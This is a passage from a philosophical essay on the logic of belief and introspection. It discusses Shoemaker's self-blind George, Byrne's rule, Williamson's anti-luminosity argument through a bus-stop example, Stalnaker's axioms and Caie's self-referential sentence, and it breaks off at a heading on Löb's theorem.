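Even if George would behave exactly like a person with ordinary self-knowledge, Shoemaker's argument still needs it to follow that George has self-knowledge. Barnett reports Amy Kind's objection that only a behaviourist has to accept this step, since everyone else thinks that two people can behave alike and differ mentally. Byrne and Paul similarly ask why Shoemaker hasn't just described a way of faking self-knowledge.

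The charge of faking fits a later version of the argument especially well. In Shoemaker's 2009 "zany argument", as he called it, George reasons from the rain to what he should say. Since it is raining, it is in anyone's interest to act accordingly, which includes letting other people know that one believes it is raining, because those who agree will then cooperate. So George should say that he believes it is raining. Fricke doubts that acting on an assumption has to include claiming to believe it, since a hospital may isolate a patient as if she had Ebola while making clear that nobody yet believes she has it. A referee pointed out to him that George starts from the fact that it is raining, not an assumption, so Shoemaker could probably repair this step.

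Fricke's other objection is harder to answer. George ends up believing that he should say "I believe that it is raining". This is a belief about what to say, and he could have it without believing that he believes it is raining. The earlier version, which starts from the Moore sentence, also shows only what he must be prepared to say, so neither argument establishes BBp.

Shoemaker answered the charge of behaviourism by appealing to evolution. Human beings have self-knowledge, and presumably they evolved it. If rational creatures would behave the same way without it, natural selection would not have favoured it. Barnett finds this reply reasonable but not decisive. He agrees that a faculty with no effect on behaviour would be odd, and concludes that self-knowledge must affect behaviour, so a self-blind man would not act like the rest of us.

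Kind (2003), in *Shoemaker, Self-Blindness and Moore's Paradox*, also argues that Shoemaker confuses self-knowledge with introspective awareness. George can know what he believes without introspecting. Kind holds that Shoemaker ignores George's ordinary third-person evidence, such as hearing himself say that it is raining, and that this evidence explains why he avoids Moore sentences. Byrne and Paul make a related point about colour blindness. People who cannot tell red from green in the usual way use other cues so successfully that most do not notice the condition, and nobody discovered it until 1798. Their success does not show that ordinary colour vision doesn't exist. Similarly, George's reasoning might be a backup for an inner sense that the rest of us have.

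These last two objections damage Shoemaker's case against inner sense, but they do not damage positive introspection, because the formula BBp does not specify how the agent came by her second belief. If George works out from his own remarks that he believes it is raining, BBp is true of him, and he satisfies the axiom as fully as someone who looked inward. He would be a counterexample if he had a belief that his behaviour did not reveal, or one that it seemed to rule out.

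### Where George would give himself away

Shoemaker considered whether George's evidence could show both that it is raining and that George does not believe it is. He argued that it could not, because a complete survey of the evidence about what George believes would include George's evidence about the weather. If that evidence clearly indicates rain, the survey cannot indicate that he does not believe it is raining.

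Byrne and Paul test the reply with an example. The cat has come in soaking wet and rain was forecast, but George is leaving the house without an umbrella, carrying important papers that rain would ruin. An observer who saw someone else do this would conclude that he did not believe it was raining. Shoemaker would add that George has the evidence of the wet cat. But having that evidence requires at least believing that the cat is wet. If George can count this as a fact about himself, he already knows one of his own beliefs, and Shoemaker cannot assume this about a man who is supposed to be self-blind. The objection seems correct, and it means George's evidence about himself can mislead him.

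Barnett argues that a man like George, who can learn his own beliefs only from his behaviour, would still avoid asserting Moore sentences, but for a reason that has nothing to do with knowing his own mind. Barnett compares George with Rachael, who has strong evidence that she is extremely averse to risk. She is taking an exam with a heavy penalty for marking a false statement as true, and one of the statements is "I, Rachael, am extremely risk-averse". She believes it, but she also thinks that an extremely risk-averse person would leave it blank. Marking it as true would therefore be evidence that it is false, so she shouldn't mark it. Similarly, if George asserted "It will rain, but I do not believe it will", his assertion would be evidence that he does believe it will rain. So he should not assert the sentence even if he believes all of it.

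This protection disappears when the two halves come separately. In one of Barnett's examples, George takes an exam in permanent ink. The first statement says that George does not believe it will rain, and a later one says that it will rain. George believes it will rain, but he left his umbrella at home, so his behaviour suggests otherwise. He therefore marks the first statement as true, which a person with ordinary self-knowledge would not do. In another example, a shop has only one kind of umbrella left, which opens only if the customer did not believe, when renting it, that it would rain. George believes it will rain but has behavioural evidence that he is undecided, so he rents one and gets wet. Anyone who knew that she expected rain would see that the umbrella was useless to her.

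If George can make these mistakes and still be rational, step 4 is false. He violates more than positive introspection, because in the exam he believes that it will rain and also believes that he does not believe it. K5c rules out this combination, as does KD4.

A defender of Shoemaker could say that George should have used step 3. Before marking the statement about himself, he could have asked whether it will rain, answered yes, and concluded that the statement was false. But the weather is not evidence about George, so if he goes only by the evidence, he seems to have no reason to consult the forecast to find out what he believes.

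### Asking whether the library is open

Gareth Evans thought that people find out what they believe by considering the world rather than themselves. Conlan, Merlo and Wright, in *Eyes Directed Outwards*, quote the well-known passage from his book *The Varieties of Reference*. If someone asks Evans whether he thinks there will be a third world war, he attends to the same facts as he would if asked whether there will be one, such as facts about armies and alliances.

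Alex Byrne turned this observation into a rule, "If p, believe that you believe that p". A person follows the rule when she believes that she believes that p because she has recognized that p. Suppose Ruth wonders whether she believes that the library is open. She asks herself whether it is open, recognizes that it is, and concludes that she believes it is. Recognizing that the library is open requires believing that it is, so her conclusion is true.

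Her conclusion that she believes the library is open would be true even if the library were closed. She could not then recognize that it was open, but she could still apply the rule if she mistakenly took it to be open, which is the same as believing that it is.

Byrne, in *Introspection and Evidence*, concludes from this that a person can gain knowledge without evidence. He thinks that a person's evidence consists only of what she knows. Ruth does not know that the library is open, since it isn't, so this premise is not part of her evidence. Yet by inferring from it, she can come to know that she believes the library is open.

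The rule works only for one's own beliefs. If Ruth used a similar rule for her friend Fred, and believed that he believes whatever is true, she would often be wrong, because Fred may not have heard the news. This explains why people have a way of knowing their own beliefs that nobody else can use, and why it is more reliable than their ways of knowing other people's beliefs.

The rule looks like a terrible inference, though, because a library's being open is almost no evidence that Ruth believes it is. Fricke reports that Matthew Boyle calls the inference mad. Byrne answers that the rule is justified simply because it succeeds in producing true beliefs. Like van Fraassen's self-transparent believer, Ruth may apply the rule only to what she accepts, not to what she merely supposes.

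Deduction could not lead Ruth to the missing belief, but Byrne's rule gives Hintikka a way to do so. A friend need only ask her whether she believes that the library is open. She answers by thinking about the library, so Hintikka could use the rule without the appeal to looking inward that he refused to make.

Richard Moran, in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), agrees with Evans that we answer the question of whether we believe p by considering the reasons for and against p. But where Byrne thinks Ruth detects her belief by a reliable method, Moran thinks she is making up her mind. She can treat her verdict about the library as what she believes because it is up to her to decide what to believe in the light of her reasons. Suppose Ruth notices that she hides her purse whenever her brother visits, and infers that she believes he would steal from her. When she considers whether he would,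 she finds no reason to think so. She may be right about her belief, but she knows it only as an observer would. BBp is true whether she knows her belief this way or by making up her mind, so positive introspection does not distinguish the two.

Ruth's belief about her brother also shows where Evans's procedure can fail. If she considers only whether he would steal from her, she will conclude that she does not believe he would. In *Introspection and Inference*, Silins therefore treats judging that p as a fallible guide to whether one believes p. Brie Gertler argues in *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief* that the procedure does not explain our special access to our beliefs. She has also objected that it may create a belief instead of revealing one. If Ruth had no view about the library until somebody asked, her answer correctly reports what she believes now, but not what she believed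 a moment earlier.

### The second belief, or the ability to form it

Gertler's second objection matters less for positive introspection than for a theory of self-knowledge. If the question leads Ruth to form a new belief about the library, she ends up with both that belief and the belief that she has it, as the axiom requires. But the procedure ensures this only after she asks the question. Before that, she may believe that the library is open and have no view about whether she believes it, as in the library model. Evans and Byrne describe an ability to reach BBp, which a person can have without having used it.

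Even if every step of Shoemaker's argument were sound, it would show only that no rational person is self-blind. The University of Notre Dame's *A guide to Shoemaker’s ‘Self-knowledge and inner sense’* (2004) points out that self-blindness is a complete lack of introspective access. A soldier who doesn't notice a wound until the battle is over is not self-blind to pain, because he has missed only one pain. Similarly, someone might be unaware of some of her beliefs without being self-blind like George. So the argument would not show that a rational person believes that she believes p whenever she believes p.

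Even if self-blindness is impossible, there is also the question of why. Shoemaker thought the nature of belief explained it. The Notre Dame guide suggests that the explanation might instead be what it takes to have the concept of belief, in which case someone could still have a belief without believing that they have it. Parrott argues for a similar conclusion from Moran's ideas. On his account, a rational person who can ascribe attitudes to herself must ordinarily take them to depend on her assessment of reasons, so she must be able to learn of them in a special way. But the belief and the belief about it remain separate states, which makes it easier to understand how people can be ignorant of their beliefs or wrong about them.

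Shoemaker later claimed less than axiom 4. In *Self-Intimation and Second-Order Belief* (2012), he still holds that believing something and believing that one believes it are connected by their nature, but only for beliefs that are *available*. A belief is available if the person is ready to assent to it, use it as a premise and let it guide what she does. Many beliefs are not available in this sense, and a person need not believe that she has them. The view also doesn't imply an endless series of beliefs, because the second-order belief may itself be unavailable, in which case no third-order belief is required.

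To get the whole axiom from Byrne's rule, we have to imagine an ideal agent who has considered every question, including those about her own beliefs, and who always follows the rule. If she believes p, she believes that she believes it. Applying the rule again, with Bp in place of p, she believes that she believes that she believes it, and so on. Axiom 4 is therefore true of her without exception. Axiom 5 need not be, because she can't apply the rule to p when she has no view about it. To conclude that she lacks a belief, she would have to start from her failure to answer the question, which is a fact about herself and not about the world. So Evans's procedure fits Hintikka's choice of KD4 rather well, as long as KD4 describes an ideal believer who has considered every question.

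### Whether weak introspection is irrational

Rieger thinks that people who fall short of this ideal need not be irrational, because weak introspection seems more like bad eyesight than like believing a contradiction. A short-sighted woman who misreads a sign may still reason well from what she thinks it says. Shoemaker's argument against self-blindness directly challenges this comparison, because if poor introspection were like poor eyesight, it could get worse until the person was self-blind, with no loss of rationality. But that argument fails, so it does not refute the comparison.

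Shoemaker had other reasons for thinking that rationality requires self-knowledge. Suppose a man believes p and believes that if p then q, and now finds evidence against q. Shoemaker held that to see a problem, he must be aware not only that the three propositions conflict but also that he believes them or has reason to. Fricke replies that he only needs to notice that there are good reasons for each of them and that they cannot all be true. If a man finds that the key is not in the drawer where he thought it was, he simply stops believing that it is there. He can also infer that he had a false belief, but he doesn't need to. Shoemaker conceded that some revision is automatic, but insisted that deliberate investigation, with experiments and data collection, requires people to know what they believe. Fricke answers that scientists keep such knowledge in notes and publications, where others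 can read it too.

Self-knowledge is useful. Winokur (2022) quotes Shoemaker's observation that people who work together need to tell one another what they believe, so that their partners can predict what they will do and correct their mistakes. But a person can lack a useful ability, such as good eyesight, without being irrational.

Barnett distinguishes three things that rationality might require of someone who believes p. She might have to know that she believes it, to believe that she believes it (positive introspection), or only not to believe that she doesn't (negative infallibility). Barnett argues that Moore's paradox supports none of these requirements. George obeys the familiar rules about evidence, consistency and choosing means to his ends, and describing him leads to no obvious contradiction. If he is irrational, he must violate some further basic rule, and we need a reason to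 accept that rule.

Barnett's view is also a problem for Rieger, who defended negative infallibility on the ground that a belief is irrational if it is certain to be false. In Barnett's counterexample, Sylvie consults an oracle whose predictions have always come true. It tells her that she will not just now come to believe any new conjunctions. She believes that this is today's prediction, and she has excellent evidence that today's prediction is true. The conjunction of these two claims will be false as soon as she believes it. Barnett thinks that she should believe it anyway, because it follows from things she rationally believes, though he admits that the case is tricky. The case weakens the argument from guaranteed error, but it does not refute negative infallibility, because it concerns a change of belief and the logics here describe beliefs at a single time.

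Cases involving expert testimony also seem to count against all three demands. Suppose a man believes that his mother loves him, but many psychologists tell him that he doesn't really believe it. Perhaps he should suspend judgement about what he believes, or even accept what they say. Barnett points out that many logicians could also tell him, falsely, that a valid inference is invalid. If expert testimony can excuse him from positive introspection, it can also excuse him from drawing valid conclusions, so the case gives no reason to give up axiom 4 while keeping axiom K.

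Still, Evans's procedure shows that introspection differs from eyesight. A short-sighted woman cannot read a distant sign by thinking harder, but Ruth can usually find out whether she believes that the library is open by thinking about the library. If she has never asked herself whether she believes it, she has made no mistake, and it is too harsh even to compare her to someone with bad eyesight. If she has asked, and says that the library is open but that she has no idea whether she believes it, something has gone wrong. On Byrne's account, she has failed to use a reliable method. That is not obviously irrational, since the premise that the library is open does not support the conclusion that she believes it is. On Moran's account, she has failed to see that in deciding about the library she was deciding what to believe, which does look like a failure of reason. So the best case for positive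 introspection as a demand of rationality depends on Moran's account, and it applies only to people who have asked themselves what they believe.

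## A belief that fades over an hour

Even someone who keeps asking herself what she believes may sometimes fail to know it. Suppose Ruth reaches a bus stop at noon, firmly believing that the buses are running today. No bus comes, and her confidence fades so slowly that she notices no change from one minute to the next. By one o'clock she no longer believes that the buses are running. Throughout the hour she thinks as hard as she can about whether she believes it. If an argument by Timothy Williamson is sound, then at some minute she still believes that the buses are running but does not know that she believes it.

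Williamson (1996) published the argument in the *Journal of Philosophy* and developed it in his book *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). He calls a condition *luminous* if anyone who is in it is in a position to know that she is, and argues that hardly any condition is luminous. In his own example, a person feels freezing at dawn, warms up very gradually and feels hot by noon. In *Luminosity Regained*, Berker (2008) lists believing something among the conditions that people naturally take to be luminous, along with being in pain and feeling cold.

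### The argument, minute by minute

Let p be "the buses are running today", and let K stand for "Ruth knows that". The argument has four premises.

1. At minute 0, Ruth believes p.
2. At minute 60, Ruth does not believe p.
3. Whenever Ruth believes p, she knows that she believes it (Bp → KBp).
4. If Ruth knows at one minute that she believes p, she still believes p at the next minute.

Premise 3 is *strong introspection*. Luminosity implies only that Ruth is in a position to know what she believes, but she is doing everything she can to find out, so if she is in a position to know it, she does. Premise 4 is the *margin-for-error* premise.

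By premise 1, Ruth believes p at minute 0. By premise 3, she then knows that she believes it, so by premise 4 she still believes p at minute 1. The same two steps take her from minute 1 to minute 2, and so on. After sixty rounds she believes p at minute 60, which contradicts premise 2. The first two premises just describe the story, so either strong introspection or the margin-for-error premise is false. Williamson rejects strong introspection. (He used steps of a millisecond, and anyone who thinks a minute too long can divide Ruth's hour more finely.)

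The argument looks like the paradox of the heap, in which taking away one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. The corresponding premise would be that if Ruth believes p at one minute, she believes it at the next. Premise 4 is weaker, because it applies only when she knows that she believes p. *Luminosity and Infallibility* adds that if we draw an exact line between believing and not believing, one step of the heap paradox becomes plainly false, but Williamson's argument survives. Wherever we draw the line, there is a last minute of belief, and we can ask whether Ruth knows at that minute that she still believes p.

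Williamson thinks she does not, because knowledge must be *safe*, meaning that the person could not easily have been wrong. Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, gives the example of someone who looks out of the window and correctly believes that it is raining, unaware that a prankster has put up a screen showing a film of rain. She does not know that it is raining, because she would have believed it even if the rain had just stopped.

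### The belief ends at minute 40

Refuting strong introspection does not refute positive introspection, Bp → BBp. To refute it by the same induction, we would need the premise that if Ruth believes at one minute that she believes p, she still believes p at the next. Safety does not support this premise, because a belief, unlike knowledge, can be unreliable or false.

Suppose that Ruth stops believing p at minute 40 but goes on believing that she believes it until minute 45.

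| Minutes | Bp | BBp |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 39 | true | true |
| 40 to 44 | false | true |
| 45 to 60 | false | false |

Positive introspection holds at every minute, since whenever Ruth believes p she also believes that she does. Strong introspection fails at minute 39. At that minute she correctly thinks that she believes p, but a minute later she thinks the same thing for much the same reasons and is wrong. Her belief at minute 39 that she believes p is therefore not safe, so it is not knowledge.

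KD4 permits the gap between minutes 40 and 44, as the following model shows. World 1 is Ruth's situation at minute 42.

| World | Buses running | Accessible | Bp | BBp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 2 and 3 | false | true |
| 2 | no | 3 | true | true |
| 3 | yes | 3 | true | true |

Accessibility here is serial and transitive. At world 1, Ruth leaves open that the buses are not running, so she does not believe that they are. But at both worlds she leaves open, she believes that they are running, so at world 1 she believes that she believes it. This is impossible in KD45, because by negative introspection she would also have to believe that she lacks the belief.

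The two introspection principles differ only because knowledge requires more than true belief. If knowledge were just true belief, KBp would mean Bp ∧ BBp, and strong introspection would be equivalent to positive introspection. In *Defining Knowledge in Terms of Belief*, Halpern, Samet and Segev (2009) prove that in many standard logics, every theorem about knowledge and belief remains true when we define knowledge as true belief. This holds, for example, when belief obeys KD45 and knowledge obeys S4. Halpern and colleagues call strong introspection "fairly non-controversial", and on that definition it would be as secure as positive introspection. Williamson's objection depends on safety, which none of these logics represents.

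Positive introspection would fail if Ruth's second belief ended before the first, say at minute 35. Since the second belief can outlast the first by five minutes, we need a reason why it couldn't also end five minutes early. Byrne's account of self-knowledge offers one, provided Ruth keeps asking herself whether she believes the buses are running. As long as she accepts that they are, she can infer that she believes it, so she has no reason to drop the second belief. After minute 40 she can no longer infer this, but she may keep the second belief out of habit. All her errors would then be of the kind KD4 allows.

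Williamson's argument does threaten positive introspection as a norm if people should also believe only what they know. At minute 39 Ruth does not know that she believes p, so by this rule she should not believe that she does, but positive introspection requires her to. A defender of KD4 could reply that Ruth cannot tell at minute 39 that she is breaking the rule. But Berker points out that if Williamson is right, the demands of rationality are not luminous either, so her inability to tell would not excuse her from them.

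### Does knowledge need a margin?

Berker objects that safety does not imply the margin-for-error premise. Safety rules out false beliefs in similar situations. If Ruth stopped believing p and stopped believing that she believed p at the same minute, she would never have a false belief about herself, and her belief that she believed p could be safe to the end. To get the margin from safety, we might add that if she believes at one minute that she believes p, she still believes at the next minute that she believes p. But that really is a heap premise, and by minute 60 it gives a false result.

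Srinivasan relies instead on a claim about what could easily have happened. People tend to believe the same things in very similar situations. Someone who judges that a jar of 1,000 marbles contains a lot of marbles is disposed to judge the same of a jar of 999, even if on this occasion she does not. Likewise, if Ruth believes at minute 39 that she believes p, she could easily still have believed this at minute 40, whether or not she did. That possible mistake is enough to make her belief at minute 39 unsafe.

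This repair assumes that the mistake is possible. Some philosophers think that we cannot be mistaken in this way about certain mental states, at least when we have thought carefully about which state we are in. Baumann, who defends BBp → Bp, would have to reject the story about minutes 40 to 44. Berker argues that Williamson cannot just assume that such views are false, because they are why many people accept luminosity.

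Weatherson (2004), in *Luminous Margins*, describes how the connection might work in the case of feeling cold. The brain state that makes a man feel cold might also be his belief that he feels cold. The belief would then stop when the feeling stops, so that belief could not have been false. Weatherson accepts that knowledge must be safe, but thinks Williamson has the wrong version of safety, on which the content of the belief must be true in all similar situations. A man who guesses that 193 plus 245 is 438 does not know it, even though the content of his belief could not have been false. He could easily have guessed 338 instead. So safety should concern the belief rather than its content. Weatherson expects few states to work like the feeling of cold, and showing that a belief about buses is also a belief about the person who holds it takes more argument.

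Williamson's second defence of the margin uses degrees of confidence, and it allows for a perfect match between a state and beliefs about it. Suppose that at minute 40 Ruth stops believing p and also stops believing that she believes p. At minute 39 she is just confident enough to count as believing that she believes p. At minute 40 she is almost as confident that she believes p, but she no longer does. Williamson holds that this misplaced confidence, even if it falls short of belief, prevents her from knowing at minute 39 that she believes p.

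Berker and others object that this sets an impossible standard. They argue that a person could not be more reliable if her confidence that she is cold falls exactly in step with how cold she feels, and she believes that she is cold exactly when she is. Srinivasan answers with the example of Henry, who watches a glass fill with water. His confidence that the glass is at least half full always equals the fraction that is full. When it is only a fifth full, he is 20% confident that it is at least half full, although anyone can see that it is not. So confidence that moves in step with the facts can still be improved. In another of her cases, Mirra is 70% confident that a row of real barns is a row of barns, which is just enough for belief, and 69% confident that a row of fakes behind it is too. It seems odd to say that she knows the first row is a row of barns.

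Mirra's case seems a good reason to accept Williamson's stricter condition for things we observe, but whether the condition applies to Ruth's beliefs about herself is less clear. *Luminous, Ergo Bright Beliefs* (2025) argues that Williamson's reasoning does not carry over straightforwardly to belief, and that we can resist the version based on confidence by looking at how people form beliefs about their own beliefs. For example, Ruth cannot apply Byrne's rule once she no longer accepts p, so her confidence that she believes p might drop suddenly instead of fading. Srinivasan grants that a sudden drop at the right moment would give a person the knowledge Williamson says she lacks, but doubts that human beings work this way. One reason to share this doubt is that habit could keep Ruth's second belief going until minute 45.

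Belief also has vaguer boundaries than Williamson's argument may suggest. Around minute 40 it may be neither true nor false that Ruth believes p, as Schwitzgebel thinks happens with Juliet. Jonathan Vogel proposes that safety should rule out only nearby beliefs that are false, not those that are neither true nor false. His example is an umpire who gets every clear pitch right but also makes calls on some borderline ones. Vogel thinks the umpire knows about the clear pitches, and by the same standard Ruth could know that she believes p for as long as she clearly does. Srinivasan disagrees about the umpire and cites another case that Vogel raises. An urn contains some perfectly red chips and some borderline ones, and a person believes that the chip about to be drawn will be red. The chip is perfectly red, but she did not know that it would be.

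Finally, one may deny that Ruth's situations at minutes 39 and 40 are similar in the way that matters. Johnson (2021), in *Disjunctive Luminosity*, answers Williamson with a disjunctivist view of self-knowledge. Disjunctivists generally hold that someone who is in a state has a different basis for believing that she is in it than someone who only seems to herself to be in it. If so, a mistake at minute 40 need not count against what Ruth believed at minute 39. Srinivasan accepts that this blocks the argument but finds the reply unconvincing, since so little changes from one moment to the next.

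Srinivasan insists that the question is whether creatures like us are luminous, because everyone can agree that some possible creature is. But possible creatures also matter for a logic of belief. An ideal believer whose confidence dropped sharply at the right moment would always satisfy strong introspection. So even if Williamson is right about people, the principle can still be part of an idealization.

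### Knowing that one knows

Williamson also uses margins for error against the KK principle, Kp → KKp, that whoever knows something knows that she knows it. By premise 4, in the last minute of her belief Ruth cannot know that she believes p, so minute 38 is the latest at which she could know it. If knowing that she knows requires a margin of its own, she could know that she knows only until minute 37. Each further layer of knowledge moves the limit one minute earlier, so even at noon, when her belief is firmest, she cannot have forty layers.

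Some critics of Williamson's main argument accept this part of it. Weatherson thinks that a feeling of cold might also be a belief about itself, but finds it quite implausible that the same is true of knowing where to buy the best Guinness. In *Anti-luminosity*, Ramachandran rejects the argument about feeling cold but still arrives at a counterexample to KK.

Daniel Greco also defended KK in 2014. He argued that someone knows p if she is in a state that, under normal conditions, she would be in only if p were true, and conditions are in fact normal. Under normal conditions, anyone in such a state knows p, so on the same account she also knows that she knows p. This suggests another reply for strong introspection. If it is abnormal for a belief about a belief to outlast the belief it is about, Ruth's mistake at minute 40 does not stop her from knowing at minute 39.

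In 2018 Nilanjan Das and Bernhard Salow defended a version of KK using Evans's idea that we learn about our attitudes by considering the world. A year later Kevin Dorst defended KK with an argument from conditionals. If Ruth knows that the library is open but allows that she may not know it, then the library is open in every possibility she allows, including those where she does not know it. She should therefore be willing to say, "If I don't know that the library is open, it's open." That sounds absurd, and KK explains why, since a person who satisfies it never allows that she may lack knowledge she has. The argument has the same form as Hintikka's argument from Moore's sentence, but it is harder to answer with a weaker principle, because Dorst's sentence requires only that Ruth allow that she may not know.

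### Stalnaker's system

Stalnaker's *On logics of knowledge and belief* (2006) gives a system in which belief inherits its introspection from knowledge. Knowledge obeys S4, which includes KK, although Stalnaker accepts KK only provisionally. Belief has one axiom of its own, D, and four other axioms connect it with knowledge.

| Axiom | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Kp → Bp | Whoever knows p believes it. |
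| Bp → KBp | Whoever believes p knows that she does. |
| ¬Bp → K¬Bp | Whoever does not believe p knows that she does not. |
| Bp → BKp | Whoever believes p believes that she knows it. |

Positive introspection takes two steps to prove. If Ruth believes p, then by strong introspection she knows that she believes p. She believes whatever she knows, so she believes that she believes p. Negative introspection follows in the same way from the third axiom.

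Halpern and colleagues' accessibility conditions show how the proof works. Because Ruth believes whatever she knows, every world that fits her beliefs also fits her knowledge. Strong introspection means that if world v fits what she knows at w, and world u fits what she believes at v, then u fits what she believes at w. It follows that if v fits her beliefs at w and u fits her beliefs at v, then u fits her beliefs at w, which is transitivity, the condition for axiom 4.

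The derivation is valid, but it adds little to the case for positive introspection because its premise, strong introspection, is more doubtful than its conclusion. Someone persuaded by the bus stop story will reject strong introspection but can still accept positive introspection on other grounds.

But she cannot just delete strong introspection from Stalnaker's list, because the other axioms already imply it, as Klein, Roy and Gratzl (2018) prove in *Knowledge, belief, normality, and introspection*. Here is one way to derive it.

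| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bp | assumption |
| 2 | BKp | from 1, by Bp → BKp |
| 3 | ¬B¬Kp | from 2, by axiom D |
| 4 | K¬B¬Kp | from 3, by ¬Bp → K¬Bp, with ¬Kp for p |
| 5 | KBp | from 4, because ¬B¬Kp implies Bp |

To see why ¬B¬Kp implies Bp, suppose that Ruth does not believe p. By the third axiom in the list, she knows that she does not believe it. Since knowing p would require believing it, she also knows, and so believes, that she does not know p.

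Another axiom must therefore be rejected, and Ruth's hour at the bus stop suggests that it is ¬Bp → K¬Bp. Between minutes 40 and 44 she does not believe p, but she does not know that she doesn't. We can also run Williamson's induction backwards from minute 60, when Ruth lacks the belief. If she always knows when she lacks it, and knowing this requires having lacked it a minute earlier too, then she lacked it at minute 59, at minute 58, and so on back to noon.

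*Logic and Topology for Knowledge, Knowability, and Belief* (2017) makes a different objection, that Stalnaker's axioms seem plausible only because we shift between what a person knows from the evidence she has and what she could come to know. Strong introspection is easier to accept if it means that Ruth could find out what she believes. But Williamson's argument also applies to this weaker claim, since Ruth spends the whole hour trying to find out.

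### Belief without KK

Klein, Roy and Gratzl ask what happens to belief in Stalnaker's system if we drop KK. The answer depends on which of two formulations we use. The first uses the axioms above. The second replaces the axioms for belief with the definition Bp ↔ ¬K¬Kp, so that Ruth believes p exactly when, for all she knows, she knows p. It also adds an axiom for knowledge to ensure that her beliefs do not contradict each other. With KK, the two formulations are equivalent, and belief obeys exactly KD45 in both.

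Without KK, the first formulation still gives exactly KD45 for belief. Neither the two-step proof of positive introspection nor the proof of strong introspection uses KK, so someone can deny that people always know what they know and still accept every principle of KD45. But the result depends on strong introspection, and anyone who gives up KK because of Williamson's argument will probably want to give up strong introspection too.

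The second formulation does much worse. In this model, adapted from Klein and colleagues, p is "the buses are running" and q is "the library is open".

| World | p | q | Worlds that fit what Ruth knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 2 | true | false | 2 and 4 |
| 3 | false | true | 3 and 4 |
| 4 | true | true | 4 |

At world 1, for all Ruth knows, she may be at world 2, where she would know p, so she believes p. She may also be at world 3, where she would know q, so she believes q. But she would not know p ∧ q at any of worlds 1, 2 and 3, so she does not believe p ∧ q. If KK held, world 4 would also fit what she knows at world 1. She knows both p and q at world 4, so she would then believe p ∧ q at world 1.

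Logicians call a logic like this *non-normal*, because the agent can believe two things without believing their conjunction. Positive and negative introspection also fail in it. Yet nobody can believe a Moore sentence. If Ruth believed p ∧ ¬Bp, then for all she knew, she knew p ∧ ¬Bp. At a world where she knew this, she would know p without believing it, which is impossible because the definition implies that whoever knows p believes it. Klein and colleagues show that a complete set of axioms for this logic needs an infinite series of increasingly strict requirements of this kind.

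The logic does not satisfy negative infallibility, B¬Bp → ¬Bp, even though it excludes belief in Moore sentences. For a counterexample, we can add a fifth world where the buses are not running and which fits what Ruth knows there and at world 4. At world 3 she now knows that she does not believe p. So at world 1 she believes p and believes that she does not believe it, although she cannot believe the conjunction. Rieger's proof that excluding Moore beliefs requires negative infallibility does not apply, because it assumes that anyone who believes two things also believes their conjunction.

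It is hard to say what state of mind this logic describes. In an example from Klein and colleagues, a company will hire two of *n* candidates, and the logic allows someone who has learned this to believe of each candidate that she will be hired. At least one candidate has a chance of at most 2/*n*, which is 2% if there are a hundred. This kind of belief is neither certainty nor high confidence, so the failure of positive introspection here is weak evidence that it fails for ordinary belief. It is better evidence that someone who gives up KK should not define belief as not knowing that one does not know.

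## "I do not believe that this sentence is true"

In 1978 the philosopher Tyler Burge discussed the sentence "I do not believe that this sentence is true", and credited the paradox it raises to the medieval logician John Buridan. When Ruth says it, the sentence is false if she believes that it is true, and true if she does not. This is less troublesome than the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", which seems to be true if it is false and false if it is true. Ruth's sentence can consistently be true and unbelieved, or false and believed. Bob can work out which once he knows what she believes, but a problem arises when Ruth herself can tell what she believes.

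Let s be the sentence, so that s ↔ ¬Bs. Caie finds it plausible to count this equivalence as a truth of logic, because it follows from the sentence's meaning and a basic principle about truth. Ruth then believes the equivalence by necessitation, and KD4 yields a contradiction.

| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | s ↔ ¬Bs | the meaning of s |
| 2 | Bs → B¬Bs | from 1, by necessitation and K |
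| 3 | Bs → BBs | axiom 4 |
| 4 | ¬Bs | from 2 and 3, by axiom D |
| 5 | s | from 1 and 4 |
| 6 | Bs | from 5, by necessitation |

If Ruth believed s, she would believe that she does not believe it, and by positive introspection she would also believe that she does believe it. These beliefs contradict each other, so she does not believe s. But then s is true, and since we have proved it in the logic, she believes it after all.

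Caie points out that s is equivalent to a Moore sentence, s ∧ ¬Bs ("s, but I do not believe s"), because s is equivalent to ¬Bs. No one whose beliefs obey KD4 can believe "It is raining but I do not believe it" either, but this leads to no contradiction, because the truth of that sentence depends partly on the weather. The truth of s depends only on whether Ruth believes it, so a proof that she can't believe s is also a proof that s is true.

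Caie's own proof considers two cases, and the first has a gap. The first case assumes that Ruth does not believe s and concludes, by closure under consequence, that she does. But closure gives her only the consequences of what she already believes, and nothing yet shows that she believes ¬Bs. Negative introspection would give her that belief. Without it, we have to take the second case first, as the table does, and apply necessitation once ¬Bs is a theorem.

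### Retreating to a weaker logic

In KD there is no contradiction, as Caie shows with a model of two worlds, each of which can access only the other.

| World | s | Accessible | Bs | Ruth's view about whether she believes s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | 2 | false | she thinks she does |
| 2 | false | 1 | true | she thinks she does not |

This is the earlier two-world model of the rain, with s in place of "it is raining" and the worlds in the opposite order. Ruth's beliefs are consistent and closed under consequence, but at both worlds she is wrong about whether she believes s.

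The model cannot give a consistent truth value to "I do not believe that I believe this sentence", because two steps always lead back to the starting world. A ring of four worlds can give consistent truth values to both this sentence and "I do not believe that this sentence is true". An endless line of worlds, each of which can access only the next, can do so for versions with any number of repetitions of "I believe that".

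Caie concludes that an ideal agent can be consistent and deductively perfect but cannot always be positively introspective as well. K5c fails in the same way, so this result gives a critic of axiom 4 no reason to prefer it. Suppose Ruth believes s. As before, she believes that she does not believe it, and negative infallibility, B¬Bs → ¬Bs, implies that she is right. This contradicts the supposition, so ¬Bs is a theorem. So is s, which is equivalent to it, and by necessitation Ruth believes s, which is a contradiction. Páez's H* has the same problem once it includes necessitation, because it is then the same logic. Any logic with K and necessitation becomes inconsistent when s is added if it rules out belief in Moore sentences, since s is equivalent to one.

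Keeping negative introspection and dropping positive introspection does not help either. In KD5, if Ruth does not believe s, she believes that she does not, infers s, and so believes s. It is therefore a theorem that she believes s. By necessitation she believes that she believes s, but she also infers from s that she does not believe s, and these two beliefs together contradict D. KD avoids the contradiction, but only because it lets Ruth believe a Moore sentence, as she does at world 2.

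### Löb's theorem

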